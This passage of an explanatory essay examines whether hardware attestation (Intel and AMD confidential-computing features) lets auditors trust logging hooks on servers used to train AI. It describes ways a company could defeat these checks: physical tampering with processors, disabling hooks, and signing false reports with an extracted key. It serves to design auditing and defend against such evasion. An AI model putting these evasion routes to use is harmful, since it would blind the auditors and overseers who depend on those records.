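Better protection inside the processor would require no guards or inspectors. Intel's Cryptographic Integrity mode, a partial example, stores a check value with each small block of memory, and the processor detects many kinds of unauthorized change when it next reads the block. The value has 28 or 29 bits (Intel's paper gives both figures), and a random change would pass a 28-bit check about once in 268 million attempts.

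The check values take up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, which makes the machine somewhat less reliable. Even with this mode on, Intel claims only partial protection against physical changes and none against replacing current data with an older copy.

According to a comment on Schneier's post, early versions of SGX could use stronger encryption because they protected at most 256 MB of memory. AI servers need to protect far more. An auditor would still have to trust the chip maker to design the protection properly and keep its keys safe. Neither Intel nor AMD has announced a server processor that fully withstands physical attack, and according to the essay, machines already in use will probably remain vulnerable because firmware cannot fix them.

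### What attestation still prevents

Many operators have only software access. If the letter-writing company rents servers from a cloud provider, its engineers can change programs and settings but cannot touch the processors. Intel claims full protection against such operators in all three rows of its table, and the auditor can still rely on the measurement to expose a missing hook.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a software flaw that could let an administrator compromise a protected virtual machine on some recent processors. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from such machines. AMD has released or scheduled firmware fixes for its flaw, and Intel says that programs can avoid the other by following its security guidance. An auditor can address these software flaws, unlike an undisclosed physical attack,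 by demanding current firmware and reviewing the program.

Attestation also makes cheating harder for a company that owns its servers. One engineer can switch off FG-Trac's hooks without leaving evidence in the log. Defeating an attested hook would require physical work by people with the right skills, any of whom might later reveal it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze says the technology is meant to make the forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and argues that a single whistleblower could ruin a cloud company that stole from its customers.

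That argument is weaker for a company that wants to hide its own conduct. Its customers have not entrusted the server to it, and its staff may share its interest in secrecy. An attack would also cost little compared with training a large model, and once the company had obtained a key, it could sign false reports until somebody revoked the key.

But attestation would make a dishonest company's intentions much clearer if someone discovered the tampering. The company can blame a missing entry in an ordinary log on a faulty hook or a forgotten setting, but it would have a hard time explaining a forged hardware signature as an accident.
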